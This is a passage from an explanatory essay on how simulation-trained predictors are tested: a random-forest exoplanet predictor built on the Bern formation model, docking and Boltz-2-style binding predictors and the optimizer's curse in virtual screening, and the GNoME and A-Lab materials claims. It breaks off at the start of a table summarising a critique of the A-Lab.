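Davoult and colleagues answer that the simulations reproduce the arrangement of planets in a system more realistically than they reproduce individual planets. Davoult, Alibert and Mishra had found that the simulations reproduce how often the different arrangements occur among observed systems. This supports using the arrangement as an input, but it doesn't test whether a given arrangement goes with a hidden Earth-like planet, which is what the random forest predicts.

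The survey can't test it either, because it barely detects planets that light. The simulated number of light planets depends on when the program stops tracking collisions. When Emsenhuber and colleagues let the planets interact for 100 million years instead of 20 million, many planets of up to four Earth masses within 3 AU of their stars disappeared, mostly by merging with one another. Some of the systems the forest learned to classify as hosts might therefore have lost their Earth-like planets in a longer run. The size of the effect on the forest is unknown, because these runs started with 100 seeds per disc and the training runs started with 20.

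Davoult and colleagues suggest repeating the exercise with other planet-formation models. Predictions shared by several models would be less likely to depend on the details of one program, although models that share assumptions could make the same wrong prediction.

### What a hit or a miss would prove

The team recommends observing the 44 systems first because "both positive and negative outcomes provide conclusive findings". Finding an Earth-like planet would support the prediction, and finding none would show that the Bern model gets the arrangement of systems wrong.

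A single correct prediction is weak evidence for the model, because such planets may be common. If 30% of comparable stars hosted them, an astronomer choosing stars without a model would be right about three times in ten. Five correct predictions in five thoroughly searched systems would be much stronger evidence, since at that rate chance alone would produce them only about once in 400 tries.

At 99% precision, the whole list should contain fewer than one non-host on average, so finding a few would be strong evidence against that figure. But astronomers can call a star a non-host only after ruling out every planet in the defined range, and no current instrument can do that for Sun-like stars. The easiest planet to detect, with three Earth masses at the warm edge of the range, moves its star at 0.43 m/s. The hardest, with half an Earth mass at the cold edge, moves its star at 0.02 m/s and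 takes almost eight years to orbit. ESPRESSO, one of the most precise spectrographs in use, has typical errors of a few tenths of a metre per second per measurement. Averaging many measurements helps, but the star's own activity also shifts its spectrum and can hide or imitate a planet.

A search that finds nothing is therefore informative only if we know what it could have found. Astronomers measure this by injection and recovery, in which they add the signal of a simulated planet to the real data and check whether their usual analysis detects it. Repeating this for many masses and periods shows which planets the data rule out. For most of the 44 systems, a search that found nothing would rule out certain large or close planets but leave smaller ones possible.

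The microlensing systems are even harder to test. Their stars are usually thousands of light years away and too faint for precise velocity measurements, and the chance alignment that revealed the planet does not repeat. About a quarter of the list may be untestable for now.

Confirming that a predicted planet does not exist would not show why the prediction failed. The Bern model could be wrong, or the catalogue could lack a planet that would have changed the forest's vote, as with HIP 41378. Observing the 44 selected systems also would not show whether any of the roughly 1,500 systems that were not selected host such a planet.

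### L 98-59 f and what confirmation takes

Since the list was made, astronomers have confirmed a planet in the right temperature range around one of its stars, L 98-59. The star is 35 light years away, has 29% of the Sun's mass, and received a 98% vote. The planet, L 98-59 f, was confirmed in 2025 as the fifth in the system. It has at least 2.8 times Earth's mass and an equilibrium temperature of 285 K. The discovery could be mistaken for the forest's first success.

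The planet was already a candidate four years earlier. In 2021, another team confirmed a fourth planet using ESPRESSO data and also noticed a weak signal that repeated every 23 days. Their statistical comparison slightly favoured four planets over five, so they left the fifth unconfirmed.

Cadieux, L'Heureux and colleagues (2025), in *Detailed Architecture of the L 98-59 System*, reanalysed the same velocity data, collected between 2018 and 2020. They measured the shift of about 22,000 individual spectral lines instead of averaging the whole spectrum, which cut the typical ESPRESSO error from 0.80 to 0.26 m/s. They also used tiny changes in the star's temperature to measure its rotation period, about 77 days, and to model the false signals that starspots cause. With these improvements, the data favoured five planets over four by a factor of about 80,000, equivalent to a detection at 5.1 standard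 deviations. The period and strength of the fifth planet's signal matched the 2021 candidate, and an injection test confirmed that the data were sensitive enough to detect it.

Although the result strongly confirms the planet, it is weak evidence that the random forest predicts well, because the data and the candidate both existed before Davoult and colleagues published their list. A prospective test, in which the prediction is fixed before the results exist, would need a planet that nobody had yet seen signs of.

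L 98-59 also met the forest's definition of a host before astronomers confirmed planet f. Planet d, known since 2019, has 1.64 Earth masses and an equilibrium temperature of 416 K, well inside both limits. Planet e may also qualify. Other systems on the list, such as Teegarden's Star and GJ 1061, also had known planets that qualified, with minimum masses between one and two Earth masses and moderate temperatures. For these stars, the forest could at best predict planets that were already in the catalogue.

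The orbits are also a problem. The temperature formula puts the 160 to 510 K range around L 98-59 at about 0.03 to 0.34 AU. Davoult and colleagues give an average range of 0.15 to 1.48 AU for simulated stars with a fifth of the Sun's mass, and their cut-off of 1.55 m/s matches a planet at the inner end of that range. Those distances would suit a star about twenty times brighter than L 98-59. Planets f and d orbit at 0.105 and 0.049 AU, too close to fall in the simulated range. For the smallest stars, the forest appears to have learned to predict planets on wider orbits than those of the planets that make L 98-59 a host.

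### A faster version of the simulator and its use on TOI-2211

The Bern model takes days to weeks to simulate each system, which limited the forest to tens of thousands of examples. In *A transformer-based generative model for planetary systems*, Alibert, Davoult and Marques (2025) trained a small transformer, the type of neural network behind large language models, to imitate it. They divided a chart of planet mass against distance into a grid of 900 cells and gave each cell its own character, so that a planetary system could be written as a string of characters, one for each planet from the innermost outwards. They trained the network on about 24,000 simulated systems to predict each character from the ones before it. It can generate millions of new systems in minutes.

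Alibert and colleagues tested the imitation by training 18 other programs to tell generated systems from Bern model systems. All did little better than guessing, with AUCs between 0.52 and 0.59. This is good evidence that the network copies its simulator faithfully. It will therefore also copy the simulator's errors, a dependence the team states clearly.

Astronomers can also use the generated systems to answer a broader question than the forest does. An astronomer who knows one planet in a system generates many systems, keeps those with a similar planet and looks at what else they contain. Alibert and colleagues tried this on TOI-469, a star with three known planets, using only planet b. About 350 of 300,000 generated systems contained a similar planet. In these, additional planets were most common near the orbits of the two real companions, though the real ones were somewhat lighter than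 the typical prediction. The team already knew about both companions, so this was a demonstration on a single example.

The University of Bern's *Artificial intelligence drives the discovery of new exoplanets* (2025) describes the group's plan to use the network with PLATO, a European space telescope designed to find thousands of planetary systems. PLATO will usually detect the planet closest to a star first, and the network would then help astronomers decide which of these stars to observe at length from the ground.

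*Searching for hot water world candidates with CHEOPS* (Egger, Cortés-Zuleta and colleagues, accepted in October 2026) applies the method to the newly studied system of TOI-2211, a star somewhat smaller than the Sun. Its known planet, TOI-2211 b, orbits every 3.1 days. The team's velocity measurements also showed a signal with a period of 15.6 days, which would correspond to a planet of at least 8.5 Earth masses. The data favoured two planets over one by a factor of 74 to 82, below the team's detection threshold of 150, so they call the second planet a candidate.

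They then generated a million systems with an updated version of the network that also predicts a planet's radius. About 1,700 contained a planet like TOI-2211 b. After removing that planet and any others with a signal below 1 m/s, they found a concentration of planets around the candidate's mass and period. The typical predicted mass was 6.7 Earth masses, and the candidate's mass is well within the one-standard-deviation range of roughly 3 to 16.

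The match is encouraging, but a match was likely anyway. The predicted range of masses is wide, and the 1 m/s filter removes light and distant planets, so part of the concentration reflects what spectrographs can detect. Egger and colleagues do not report how often a detectable planet in an unrelated system would have matched equally well. They also found the signal before consulting the network, so the network did not guide the search. More velocity measurements could settle whether the candidate exists. But at 683 K it is too hot to count as Earth-like, and confirming it would support the Bern model's account of close-in planets without testing its predictions about temperate ones.

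## Ranking drug candidates by simulated binding

Astronomers may need years to find out whether a star on the planet predictor's list has an Earth-like planet, but chemists learn much sooner whether a docking program chose well. When Luttens and colleagues ordered 45 molecules that a supplier had to make, the order took four to five weeks. In *Virtual screening. Validated*, the blogger medchemash describes a public collection of laboratory results for 3,729 molecules that docking had picked for 11 targets.

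These results make drug discovery a good place to study a problem that grows with the size of a search. A chemist who keeps the hundred best-scoring molecules out of a billion will keep some good ones, but also those whose scores most overstate how well they bind.

### How a docking program scores a molecule

Luttens and colleagues used the docking program DOCK3.7, which holds the protein rigid and tries up to 400 stored shapes for each molecule. The score is an estimated energy, and lower means a better fit. It combines forces between nearby atoms, forces between electric charges, and a penalty for pulling the molecule out of the surrounding water.

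Every part of docking is approximate. Real proteins flex when a molecule binds. The program also needs to know where each molecule's charges and hydrogen atoms sit, and the software that prepares molecules by the billion sometimes gets this wrong. The score comes in units of binding energy but predicts binding strength poorly. *Large-scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1–ligand complexes* (Kim, Correy and colleagues, 2026) compared DOCK scores with measured strength for 202 molecules made to bind a coronavirus protein and found a correlation of 0.23, where 1 would be perfect and 0 would be no relation. Chemists use docking anyway because it is fast and does far better at the coarser task of separating likely binders from the bulk of a library.

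### Predicting docking scores with a trained model

Luttens and colleagues trained a set of decision trees as a stand-in for docking. They described each molecule by a fingerprint, a list of the small groups of atoms it contains. Of the million molecules they docked, they used 800,000 for training and 200,000 for calibration.

A method called conformal prediction uses the calibration molecules to compute how typical the model's output for each new molecule would be of molecules that dock well, and how typical of those that dock badly. The chemist chooses an acceptable error rate, and the method labels molecules so that the share of wrong labels stays near that rate. This guarantee applies only to docking scores, not actual binding, and it holds if the new molecules come from the same population as the docked sample.

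The team applied the model to 3.5 billion molecules and the D2 dopamine receptor, a target for drugs against Parkinson's disease. The model labelled 24 million molecules as likely to dock well. The team docked the 5 million with the most confident labels, and 49% of them reached a score that only 1% of random molecules reach. This reduced the computation needed by a factor of 568. By the same calculation, docking only the best million at the end would have reduced it by a factor of about 1,600.

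The shortcut misses some of the best-scoring molecules. In a trial on 235 million molecules whose docking scores the team already had, the strictest setting kept 64% of the 10,000 best scorers for the dopamine receptor and 80% for a second receptor.

Mailhot, Holland and colleagues (2026), in *Chemical Distance-Based Acceleration of Large Library Docking with ChemSTEP*, reached a similar result without training a model. Their program docks a random sample, chooses up to 100 varied molecules from the best scorers, docks the library molecules that most resemble them, and repeats. In a library of 13.2 billion molecules, it found about 75% of the top scorers after selecting 0.1% of the library. Mailhot and colleagues multiply the library's size by the share of top scorers found to get an effective library size, here 9.9 billion molecules.

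They also point out that the docking program alone determines which molecules score highest. A shortcut only finds those molecules sooner, and a perfect one would return the same list as exhaustive docking, including its mistakes. Faster methods therefore do not by themselves correct docking errors, and they let chemists search libraries in which extreme errors are more numerous.

### Why the best scores are too good

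The effect follows from a short calculation. Suppose that a molecule's score s is its true quality q plus an error e, with higher scores better:

s = q + e

Measure all three from the library's average, so that each has a mean of zero. Let q and e be independent and normally distributed, with variances σq² and σe². The best straight-line prediction of q from s has a slope equal to the covariance of q and s divided by the variance of s. Because the error is unrelated to the quality, the covariance is σq², and the variance of the score is σq² + σe². For normal variables this line gives the exact average, so:

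expected true quality = s × σq² ÷ (σq² + σe²)

If real quality and scoring error have equal variance, a candidate's expected quality is half its score. On average, the other half of a high score is error in the candidate's favor.

If true quality and error both have variance 1, the score has a standard deviation of √2, or 1.41. A score that only one molecule in a million exceeds is then 4.75 standard deviations, or 6.7, above the average. Half of that, about 3.4, is expected to be true quality, and the other half error. About one molecule in 2,600 has a true quality that high, so the search has found a molecule much better than a random draw, but far less rare than its score suggests.

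The same result can be written using the correlation r between score and quality. A molecule whose score is z standard deviations above average has an expected quality z × r standard deviations above average. When quality and the error in the score have equal variances, r = 0.71. If r were 0.3, a molecule with a one-in-a-million score would have an expected quality that about one molecule in 13 matches or exceeds.

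Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The optimizer's curse* and showed that it occurs even when the estimates are unbiased. In their simplest example, three options are all worth zero, and each has an unbiased estimate with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so whoever chooses that option should expect its value to fall short of the estimate by 0.85. The expected shortfall is smaller when the options differ in value. Smith and Winkler corrected some of their figures in 2007, but this pattern still held.

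Their remedy is to adjust each estimate before choosing, using Bayes' rule and a prior distribution for the true values. In the example above, this means halving every score. The lecture slides *Info-Gap Theory and the Optimizer's Curse* (2025) note that the distributions are hard to obtain in practice. In docking, chemists can estimate them only by testing many molecules with good, middling and poor scores. Halving every score corrects the chemist's expectations but doesn't change the order of the list. The adjustment changes which molecules to test only if some scores are more reliable than others and the chemist knows which.

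### When a few errors are enormous

With normal errors, a larger library is still worth searching. In the example, a one-in-a-billion score is 8.5 and the expected quality is 4.2, so the gap between score and quality grows, but the quality of the pick also improves. This changes if the errors have a heavy tail, meaning very large errors are rare but much more common than under a normal distribution.

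The table below keeps the earlier assumptions, except that one molecule in 100,000 now has an error drawn from a distribution ten times as wide. The numbers are invented to show the effect.

| Score | Expected quality, normal errors only | Expected quality with rare gross errors | Chance that the score is a gross error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.7 | 3.4 | 3.1 | 8% |
| 8.5 | 4.2 | 0.15 | 98% |

Above a certain point, molecules with higher scores are less likely to bind well. Few molecules can reach 8.5 through strong binding and ordinary random error combined, so nearly all that do get there through unusual scoring errors.

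Lyu, Irwin and Shoichet (2023), in *Modeling the expansion of virtual screening libraries*, found this pattern in real docking scores. They docked between 344 million and 1.7 billion molecules against each of three receptors, then drew random subsets of increasing size and tracked the top 5,000 scores in each. These scores improved steadily with every tenfold increase in library size. The single best score improved faster than the rest, but when the team inspected the molecules behind it, they found artefacts that scored well because of a flaw in the scoring function.

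The scoring errors differed between receptors. For the dopamine D4 receptor, many of the artefacts were molecules twisted into strained shapes that would require a lot of energy in reality. For the sigma-2 receptor, the program underestimated the energy some molecules need to leave water. It also scored many in the wrong tautomer, a form with a hydrogen atom in a different place. When the team docked 1.3 billion molecules against sigma-2, more than 98 of the top 100 had the wrong tautomer. Such artefacts were almost absent beyond the top 100,000.

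Programmers can fix a flaw in the scoring method once they know about it, but these errors are so rare that the usual checks on a few thousand known molecules miss them. Lyu and colleagues consider artefacts that make up 0.001% of a library and outscore everything else. If researchers test the 100 top-scoring molecules from a library of a million, ten of them would be artefacts. A library of a billion would contain 10,000 artefacts, so all 100 molecules tested would be artefacts.

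Their general remedy is to test molecules from a range of ranks. In a simulation, they picked 20 molecules from the top 100, 20 from the next 900, and so on down to rank one million. For large libraries, this cut the share of artefacts from 100% to between 25% and 50%. They argue that including lower-ranked molecules reduces the chance of finding binders only slightly, because the top million of a billion molecules may have similar scores and similar chances of binding. The size of the reduction depends on the protein. In the enzyme screens described next, the hit rate levelled off at about the top one in 250,000, or the top 4,000 of a billion. Picks from much further down would have had a lower chance of success.

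### Three libraries tested against one enzyme

The most thorough laboratory tests of whether larger libraries help have used AmpC β-lactamase, an enzyme that bacteria use to destroy penicillin and related drugs. Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of library size and scale of testing on virtual screening*, docked 1.7 billion molecules against it and tested 1,521. An earlier screen had docked 99 million and tested 44. Mailhot and colleagues later docked all 360 million negatively charged molecules from the library of 13.2 billion, since only that kind was likely to block the enzyme, and tested 241 of the best.

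In the table, a molecule is a hit if its inhibition constant is below about 400 micromolar. The constant is a concentration, and a lower value means tighter binding. The middle row covers the 1,296 well-behaved molecules that scored in the top 1% of the library.

| Molecules in library | Tested | Hits | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 million | 44 | 5 | 11% |
| 1.7 billion | 1,296 | 290 | 22% |
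| 13.2 billion | 241 | 106 | 44% |

The hit rates rise with library size, but the rows are hard to compare. Five hits in 44 tests is compatible with a true rate from about 4% to 25%, so the first two rows alone don't establish that the rate doubled. Liu and colleagues drew smaller samples from their own results and found that the hit rate became stable only when a sample contained several hundred molecules. The last two rows also differ in how strictly the chemists selected molecules, since all 241 in the last row scored in about the top one in 250,000.

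Comparisons of equal numbers of molecules give better support for larger libraries. According to medchemash, the same number of top picks (44) from the 1.7-billion-molecule library had a hit rate of 47.7%. That gap is too wide to be explained by the small sample size. Mailhot and colleagues compared 187 molecules from the largest library with the 187 best-scoring tested molecules from the 1.7-billion-molecule library. They found 27 inhibitors stronger than 13 micromolar among those from the largest library and 11 among those from the smaller one. The strongest inhibitors had constants of 0.22 and 0.86 micromolar, respectively.

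These are successes by the standards of drug screening, where Medchemash notes that hit rates between 0.1% and 1% are not unusual. Liu and colleagues found that hit rates and binding strength improved steadily with the docking score, so the score is informative throughout the range they tested. But it orders the best molecules only roughly. The strongest inhibitor in the 1.7-billion-molecule screen, at 0.46 micromolar, ranked 391st by score among the molecules tested.

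The results are consistent with the warning about artefacts, because the chemists filtered the top of the list before choosing molecules. They excluded molecules without a negative charge, and Mailhot and colleagues report that most such molecules near the top of the screen of 1.7 billion had scored well only because of flaws in the scoring function. People then looked over the remaining candidates. This filtering depends on decades of knowledge about one enzyme. Across three targets, Mailhot and colleagues found that hit rates peaked at about the top one in 100,000, and in their experience artefacts start to appear at ranks higher than the top one in a million.

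Luttens and colleagues had a less favourable result at the dopamine receptor. They tested 31 top-ranked molecules from their 3.5 billion and confirmed two binders, at 3.0 and 3.8 micromolar. Both fully activated the receptor, making them useful starting points for a drug. The 6% hit rate was similar to that of earlier screens of smaller libraries, though 31 tests are too few to say whether the larger library helped. The team concludes that docking accuracy may now limit progress.

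Their search for a molecule that binds two receptors at once is better evidence for using a large library. Fewer than 0.02% of random molecules docked well to both receptors. The model raised that share to 3.8% among the 5 million molecules the team docked. The team tested 45 molecules, and one bound both receptors, though weakly. A library of a few million molecules would have offered few such candidates.

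A shortcut may also improve on the docking scores it imitates. When Mailhot and colleagues stopped their similarity search early, the molecules it had found had a higher hit rate for strong inhibitors than the full list of top scorers. They suggest that large families of similar molecules are easier to reach and more promising. The optimizer's curse may explain why they are more promising, since a high score is less likely to be a one-off error when many related molecules also score well.

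### Predictors that learn from measurements and simulations

If the scoring function is the weak point, chemists can replace it with a model trained on laboratory results. The best-known open model of this kind is Boltz-2 (Passaro, Corso and colleagues, 2025). Like Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 3, it is a co-folding model. These models take a protein's sequence and a molecule's formula and predict the shape of the two bound together. Boltz-2 also predicts how tightly they bind.

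Its training data mix real and computed examples. For shapes, the team used experimental structures released before June 2023, simulations of how proteins move, and confident predictions by two earlier models. For binding strength, they used laboratory measurements from public databases, which overrepresent the proteins and chemistry that drug companies have favoured. They also added untested pairs of proteins and molecules that they assumed did not bind, to cover more of the chemistry around each protein and to keep the model from learning quirks of the screening data. Each pair matched a protein with a molecule known to bind a different protein, excluding molecules that resembled the first protein's known binders.

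Boltz-2 is thus only partly trained on simulated data, and its errors should differ from those of docking. Passaro and colleagues compared it with free-energy perturbation, a detailed simulation that computes how binding energy changes as one molecule turns into another. On standard sets of related molecules, Boltz-2 came close to the simulation's accuracy and ran more than 1,000 times faster.

They also used it to guide a program that designs new molecules for TYK2, a protein involved in immune signalling. The designs looked strong, but the evidence came from another simulation, not a laboratory. Agreement between the two methods is useful because they work differently, but it does not replace a laboratory test, since the designs had extreme values of one computed score and were checked only against another.

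Several groups have since built on this approach. SandboxAQ's *AQAffinity* (2026) adds a predictor of binding strength to OpenFold3, an open model similar to AlphaFold 3. *Nesso-1* (Shenoy, Errington and colleagues, 2026) uses a coarser representation of the molecules and matches or exceeds Boltz-2's accuracy. It takes about one second per prediction, less than a tenth of the time Boltz-2 needs. At that speed, a billion molecules would take 32 years on one graphics processor, or about 12 days on 1,000. Searches by predicted binding strength could therefore soon reach the size at which docking's rarest errors appeared. Nobody yet knows what the corresponding artefacts of these models look like.

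### Whether the predictors learned the physics

A co-folding model could do well by recognising molecules and proteins similar to those in its training data. Kim and colleagues cite earlier studies in which success increased with that similarity. They also describe a test in which researchers altered a protein so that bulky groups filled its binding site. No molecule could fit there, but the models still placed molecules in the site with high confidence.

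Kim and colleagues ran a fairer test of practical use, with unpublished X-ray structures of a coronavirus protein, Mac1, bound to 489 different molecules. The structures were determined too late for the models to have trained on them. AlphaFold 3 and a similar model, Chai-1, placed about 70% of the molecules within 2 ångströms (roughly the width of an atom) of their true position. Boltz-2 placed 53% and DOCK3.7 placed 40%. Accuracy did not depend on how closely a molecule resembled the training examples, which counts against simple memorisation. However, up to 326 other Mac1 structures were public before the training cut-offs, so the protein itself was not new to the models.

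In 20 of the structures, a loop of Mac1 swings open to make room for the molecule. AlphaFold 3 predicted none of these openings but still often placed the molecule correctly. Kim and colleagues take this as a sign that the models learn typical patterns of contact rather than the underlying physics.

Boltz-2's predictions of binding strength had a correlation of 0.6 with the measurements for the 202 Mac1 molecules, compared with 0.23 for docking. The predicted strengths were off by a factor of about 15 on average, mostly because Boltz-2 overestimated how tightly the molecules bind. Rescaling the predictions using the measured values reduced the typical error to a factor of 3.5, compared with about 5 for guessing the average strength for every molecule.

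Ranking a mixture of binders and non-binders is a different task, and the one that matters for choosing which molecules to test. Kim and colleagues applied the models to 2,340 laboratory-tested molecules from three docking screens. The table gives the AUC, the chance that a random binder outscores a random non-binder.

| Target | Molecules tested | DOCK | Boltz-2 | AlphaFold 3 confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
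| Sigma-2 receptor | 506 | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.56 |
| AmpC β-lactamase | 1,293 | 0.77 | 0.68 | 0.61 |
| Dopamine D4 receptor | 541 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.46 |

Boltz-2 ranked candidates better than docking on one target, worse on another and equally well on the third. Docking is about 10,000 times faster. AlphaFold 3's confidence score was nearly useless for ranking because it was designed to estimate whether a molecule's predicted position is right, not whether the molecule binds at all.

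Kim and colleagues concede that the comparison may be unfair to co-folding, because the original teams had used docking to choose the molecules. The lists therefore leave out any binder that Boltz-2 would have found and docking would have missed. But choosing molecules this way also removes most of the obviously bad ones, which makes docking's remaining task harder. The lists do include some molecules with mediocre and poor docking scores, which the teams had tested on purpose.

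*Rise of AI Technologies in Virtual Screening* (Cecchini and Sinenka, University of Strasbourg, 2026) covered more targets and clearly favoured Boltz-2. It compared methods for rescoring hit lists from ten very large docking screens. Boltz-2 was the best classifier, with twice the success rate of any other method tested. The two studies are compatible if the model's value varies a lot from protein to protein, as it did across the three targets in the table. A chemist starting on a new protein can't yet predict how well Boltz-2 will work on it.

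Using both scores is safer because their errors are only weakly related. In the earlier example with equal variances, averaging two equally good scores with independent errors halves the error variance, which raises the expected quality of a one-in-a-million pick from 3.4 to 3.9. The gain could be larger where rare artefacts dominate, since a molecule that gets a high score because of a flaw in one scoring function will rarely benefit from a flaw in the other.

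### Confirmed hits and blind contests

The successors of Boltz-2 also have some laboratory results. BoltzMol-1, released in June 2026 by the company that now develops the Boltz models, searches for small molecules that bind a given protein. *Boltz built its drug-discovery API 'for agents as much as for people'* (Buntz, 2026) reports a test on ten targets, including types that chemists find difficult, such as the surfaces where two proteins meet. BoltzGen, a model from the same series released in November 2025, has a different task: it designs new proteins and peptides that bind a target, rather than choosing small molecules from a library. *BoltzMol-1, BoltzProt-1 and the Boltz API* (LabCritics) reports a hit rate for BoltzGen of about 66% on nine novel targets, with at most 15 designs tested for each.

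Deep Origin (2026), a company that combines machine learning with physical calculations, searched 80 billion virtual molecules and found active ones for all four proteins it tried. For one protein, CD73, 30.6% of the tested molecules were hits, which the company says is about 100 times the rate of an earlier machine-learning screen. The comparison is fair only if both screens counted hits in the same way. Deep Origin chose the targets itself, as the developer of BoltzMol-1 did.

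Blind contests avoid that problem because the organisers choose the target and withhold the answers. In the Polaris-ASAP contest, teams predicted how molecules bind to proteins from two coronaviruses. Passaro and colleagues report that the top six entries all used co-folding models, which the teams had trained further on 770 structures supplied by the organisers. This is strong evidence that such models can predict binding positions on familiar proteins. Boltz-2 would have beaten the leading entries in that contest and every entry in the binding-strength part of another contest, CASP16. Passaro and colleagues ran both comparisons after the contests had ended, so these results are weaker evidence than a blind entry.

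The CACHE challenges set the task closest to real drug discovery. Teams choose molecules they expect to bind a protein, and an independent laboratory tests them. The first target was part of LRRK2, a protein linked to Parkinson's disease. Twenty-three teams each picked up to 100 molecules, and 73 of the 1,955 tested (just under 4%) showed binding in the first round. After a second round testing related molecules, seven chemical families, from seven teams, had passed two different kinds of test, with binding strengths between 18 and 140 micromolar. These are weak starting points, but no molecule was previously known to bind that part of the protein. Teams that used machine learning to speed up their docking did about as well as teams that docked every molecule.

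## Predicting new materials and checking that they were made

In searches for new crystals, the check that a material was made can depend on the same method that predicted it. Tests of molecules that a docking program ranked highly avoid this problem, because the measurement does not depend on the docking score. Researchers use density functional theory (DFT), the usual way to compute a crystal's energy, to choose which crystals to make. Some also use it to compute the X-ray pattern by which they identify the product, so an error common to both steps can make a failure look like a success. The best-known dispute over such an error concerns the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, California, whose developers reported in 2023 that it had made 41 new materials in 17 days.

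### Formation energy and the convex hull

DFT computes a crystal's energy from the density of its electrons instead of following every electron separately, which would take far too long for more than a few atoms. One part of the energy has no known exact formula, so the program uses an approximation. Researchers then calculate the formation energy:

formation energy = (energy of the compound − energy of the same atoms as pure elements) ÷ number of atoms

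A negative formation energy means that the compound has less energy than its separate elements. The compound may still be unstable, because the same atoms may have even less energy as a mixture of other compounds.

Suppose elements A and B form a compound AB with a formation energy of −1.00 electronvolts (eV) per atom, and someone proposes A₃B at −0.40. The four atoms of A₃B could instead form one unit of AB and two atoms of pure A. Half the atoms would be at −1.00 and half at 0, an average of −0.50. A₃B is 0.10 eV, or 100 millielectronvolts (meV), per atom above this mixture, so it should break down. At −0.60 it would be 100 meV per atom below the mixture and would count as stable.

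On a chart of formation energy against composition, the lowest energies that any compound or mixture can reach form a boundary called the convex hull. Crystals on the hull are stable according to the calculation, and a crystal's height above the hull measures how unstable it is.

Whether A₃B looks stable depends on the energy of AB as well as its own. If the program wrongly put AB at −0.70, the mixture would average −0.35, and A₃B at −0.40 would look stable. Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023) encountered an error of this kind with the A-Lab, which they describe in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*. DFT put the well-known compound LaMnO₃ 120 meV per atom above the hull, which made a related compound, La₅Mn₅O₁₆, look stable. Every attempt to make La₅Mn₅O₁₆ produced LaMnO₃ instead.

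Leaving a competing compound off the chart also makes too many crystals look stable, because adding a compound can lower the hull but never raise it.

### Heat, disorder and the route to a crystal

The hulls in the large databases describe crystals at absolute zero, while chemists typically make them at around 1,000 °C. At high temperature, similar elements tend to mix. Two metals that could take up separate positions in a regular arrangement may instead share one kind of position at random, which crystallographers call compositional disorder. Random mixing lowers the free energy, the quantity that decides which form is stable at a given temperature. For each shared position, it lowers it by:

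−kT × Σ x ln x

where k is Boltzmann's constant, T is the temperature in kelvin and x is the share of each element. In Mg₃NiO₄, three-quarters of the metal atoms are magnesium and a quarter are nickel. At 1,000 °C, completely random mixing lowers the free energy by 62 meV per metal atom, or 31 meV per atom counting the oxygen. An ordered arrangement must therefore have at least 31 meV per atom less energy than the random one to be the stable form at that temperature. Many crystals in the databases beat their computed competitors by less than this.

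DFT needs a definite element in every position, so it can't directly represent a position that different elements share at random. Databases such as the Materials Project, a public collection of DFT results, list ordered structures instead.

The hull also doesn't show how to make a crystal. When chemists heat mixed powders, the ingredients tend to react in pairs and form intermediate compounds. The reaction can stall there if turning the intermediates into the target would release little energy. The A-Lab's early recipes for CaFe₂P₂O₉ produced two intermediates with only 8 meV per atom left to release. Different ingredients produced an intermediate with 77 meV per atom left, and the yield rose by about 70%.

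### GNoME's candidates and the A-Lab's targets

GNoME, a system that Google DeepMind published in 2023, greatly increased the number of predicted crystals. *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery* (Merchant, Batzner and colleagues, 2023) reports that decades of experiments had catalogued about 20,000 crystals that are stable according to DFT calculations. Researchers had raised this to 48,000, mostly by swapping elements in known structures and computing the results. GNoME also started from known crystals but, according to the review *Artificial Intelligence Empowered New Materials*, swapped elements more freely and sometimes replaced only some of the atoms in equivalent positions. Graph networks, which treat a crystal as a set of atoms linked to their neighbours, filtered the candidates. DFT calculations on the promising ones then supplied new training data for the networks.

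This produced as many as 2.2 million new structures. Some of the swaps replace only some of the equivalent atoms, which gives a crystal in which two elements alternate in a fixed pattern. In a furnace the two elements may mix instead, and the prediction would miss that disorder. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) reports that Cheetham and Seshadri, who reviewed the GNoME set, found little evidence that its candidates were at once new, credible and useful. The review *From prediction to realization* counts millions of structures that AI has identified as stable, but only several hundred that had been made by the time it was published.

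The A-Lab's developers wanted to speed up the testing. They took Materials Project crystals that lay on the hull or less than 10 meV per atom above it and had no match in the Inorganic Crystal Structure Database (ICSD), the main catalogue of measured structures. They cross-checked these against Google DeepMind's data, dropped compositions that appeared in two collections of published work, and excluded compounds that react with air. This left 146 candidates, and they chose 58 whose ingredients they could easily get.

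For each target, a model trained on published syntheses proposed up to five sets of ingredients, and another model proposed a temperature. Robots weighed the powders, mixed them with ethanol and ceramic balls, and heated them for four hours. They ground the cooled product and measured its X-ray pattern in eight minutes. If less than half of the product was the target, a planning program proposed new recipes, using the reactions it had already recorded and energies computed with DFT, which had also informed the choice of targets. Only 30% of the 353 recipes produced their target.

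### How a network trained on simulated patterns identified the powders

X-rays reflect strongly from evenly spaced planes of atoms only at angles θ that satisfy Bragg's law:

wavelength = 2 × spacing × sin θ

Ordered Mg₃NiO₄ would repeat every 4.20 ångströms. With the usual copper X-ray source, this spacing gives a peak at a 2θ angle of 21.1°. The height of a peak depends on which elements sit in the planes, because atoms with more electrons scatter X-rays more strongly. A powder contains crystals facing in all directions, so its pattern is a single row of peaks. If the powder is a mixture, the patterns of its ingredients overlap.

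*A probabilistic deep learning approach to automate the interpretation of multi-phase diffraction spectra* (2021) introduced the network that read these patterns. Szymanski, Bartel and colleagues trained it on patterns simulated from crystal structures, because well-curated measured patterns are scarce. They varied the position, height and width of the simulated peaks to imitate strained, unevenly oriented or very small crystals.

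The variations largely closed the sim-to-real gap for crystals like those in the training set. The network identified 94% of the compounds both in simulated patterns with one distortion at a time and in comparable measured patterns. Another group's earlier network, trained on simulated patterns for a related task, scored only 54% on measured ones.

The A-Lab's targets had no measured structures, so the team simulated their diffraction patterns from the DFT structures. DFT overestimates crystal volumes, by an average of 4.3% across 11,519 known structures. An error of that size shifts a peak near 40° by about 0.6°. The A-Lab supplement describes another set of networks that corrected the volumes and cut the average error to 1.8%.

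After the network identified the likely compounds, a second program checked them by Rietveld refinement. This method adjusts the sizes and proportions of the proposed crystals until the computed pattern matches the measured one as closely as possible. The program learned to do this from eight patterns of a single compound, Li₂MnO₃. If its fit was poor, people took over the refinement.

### The critique by Leeman and colleagues

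Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) examined the products again in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* and concluded that none of them was a new material. They found at least one of these problems in 35 of the 36 products that the A-Lab's developers had classed as full successes:

| Problem | Products affected |
|---|---|
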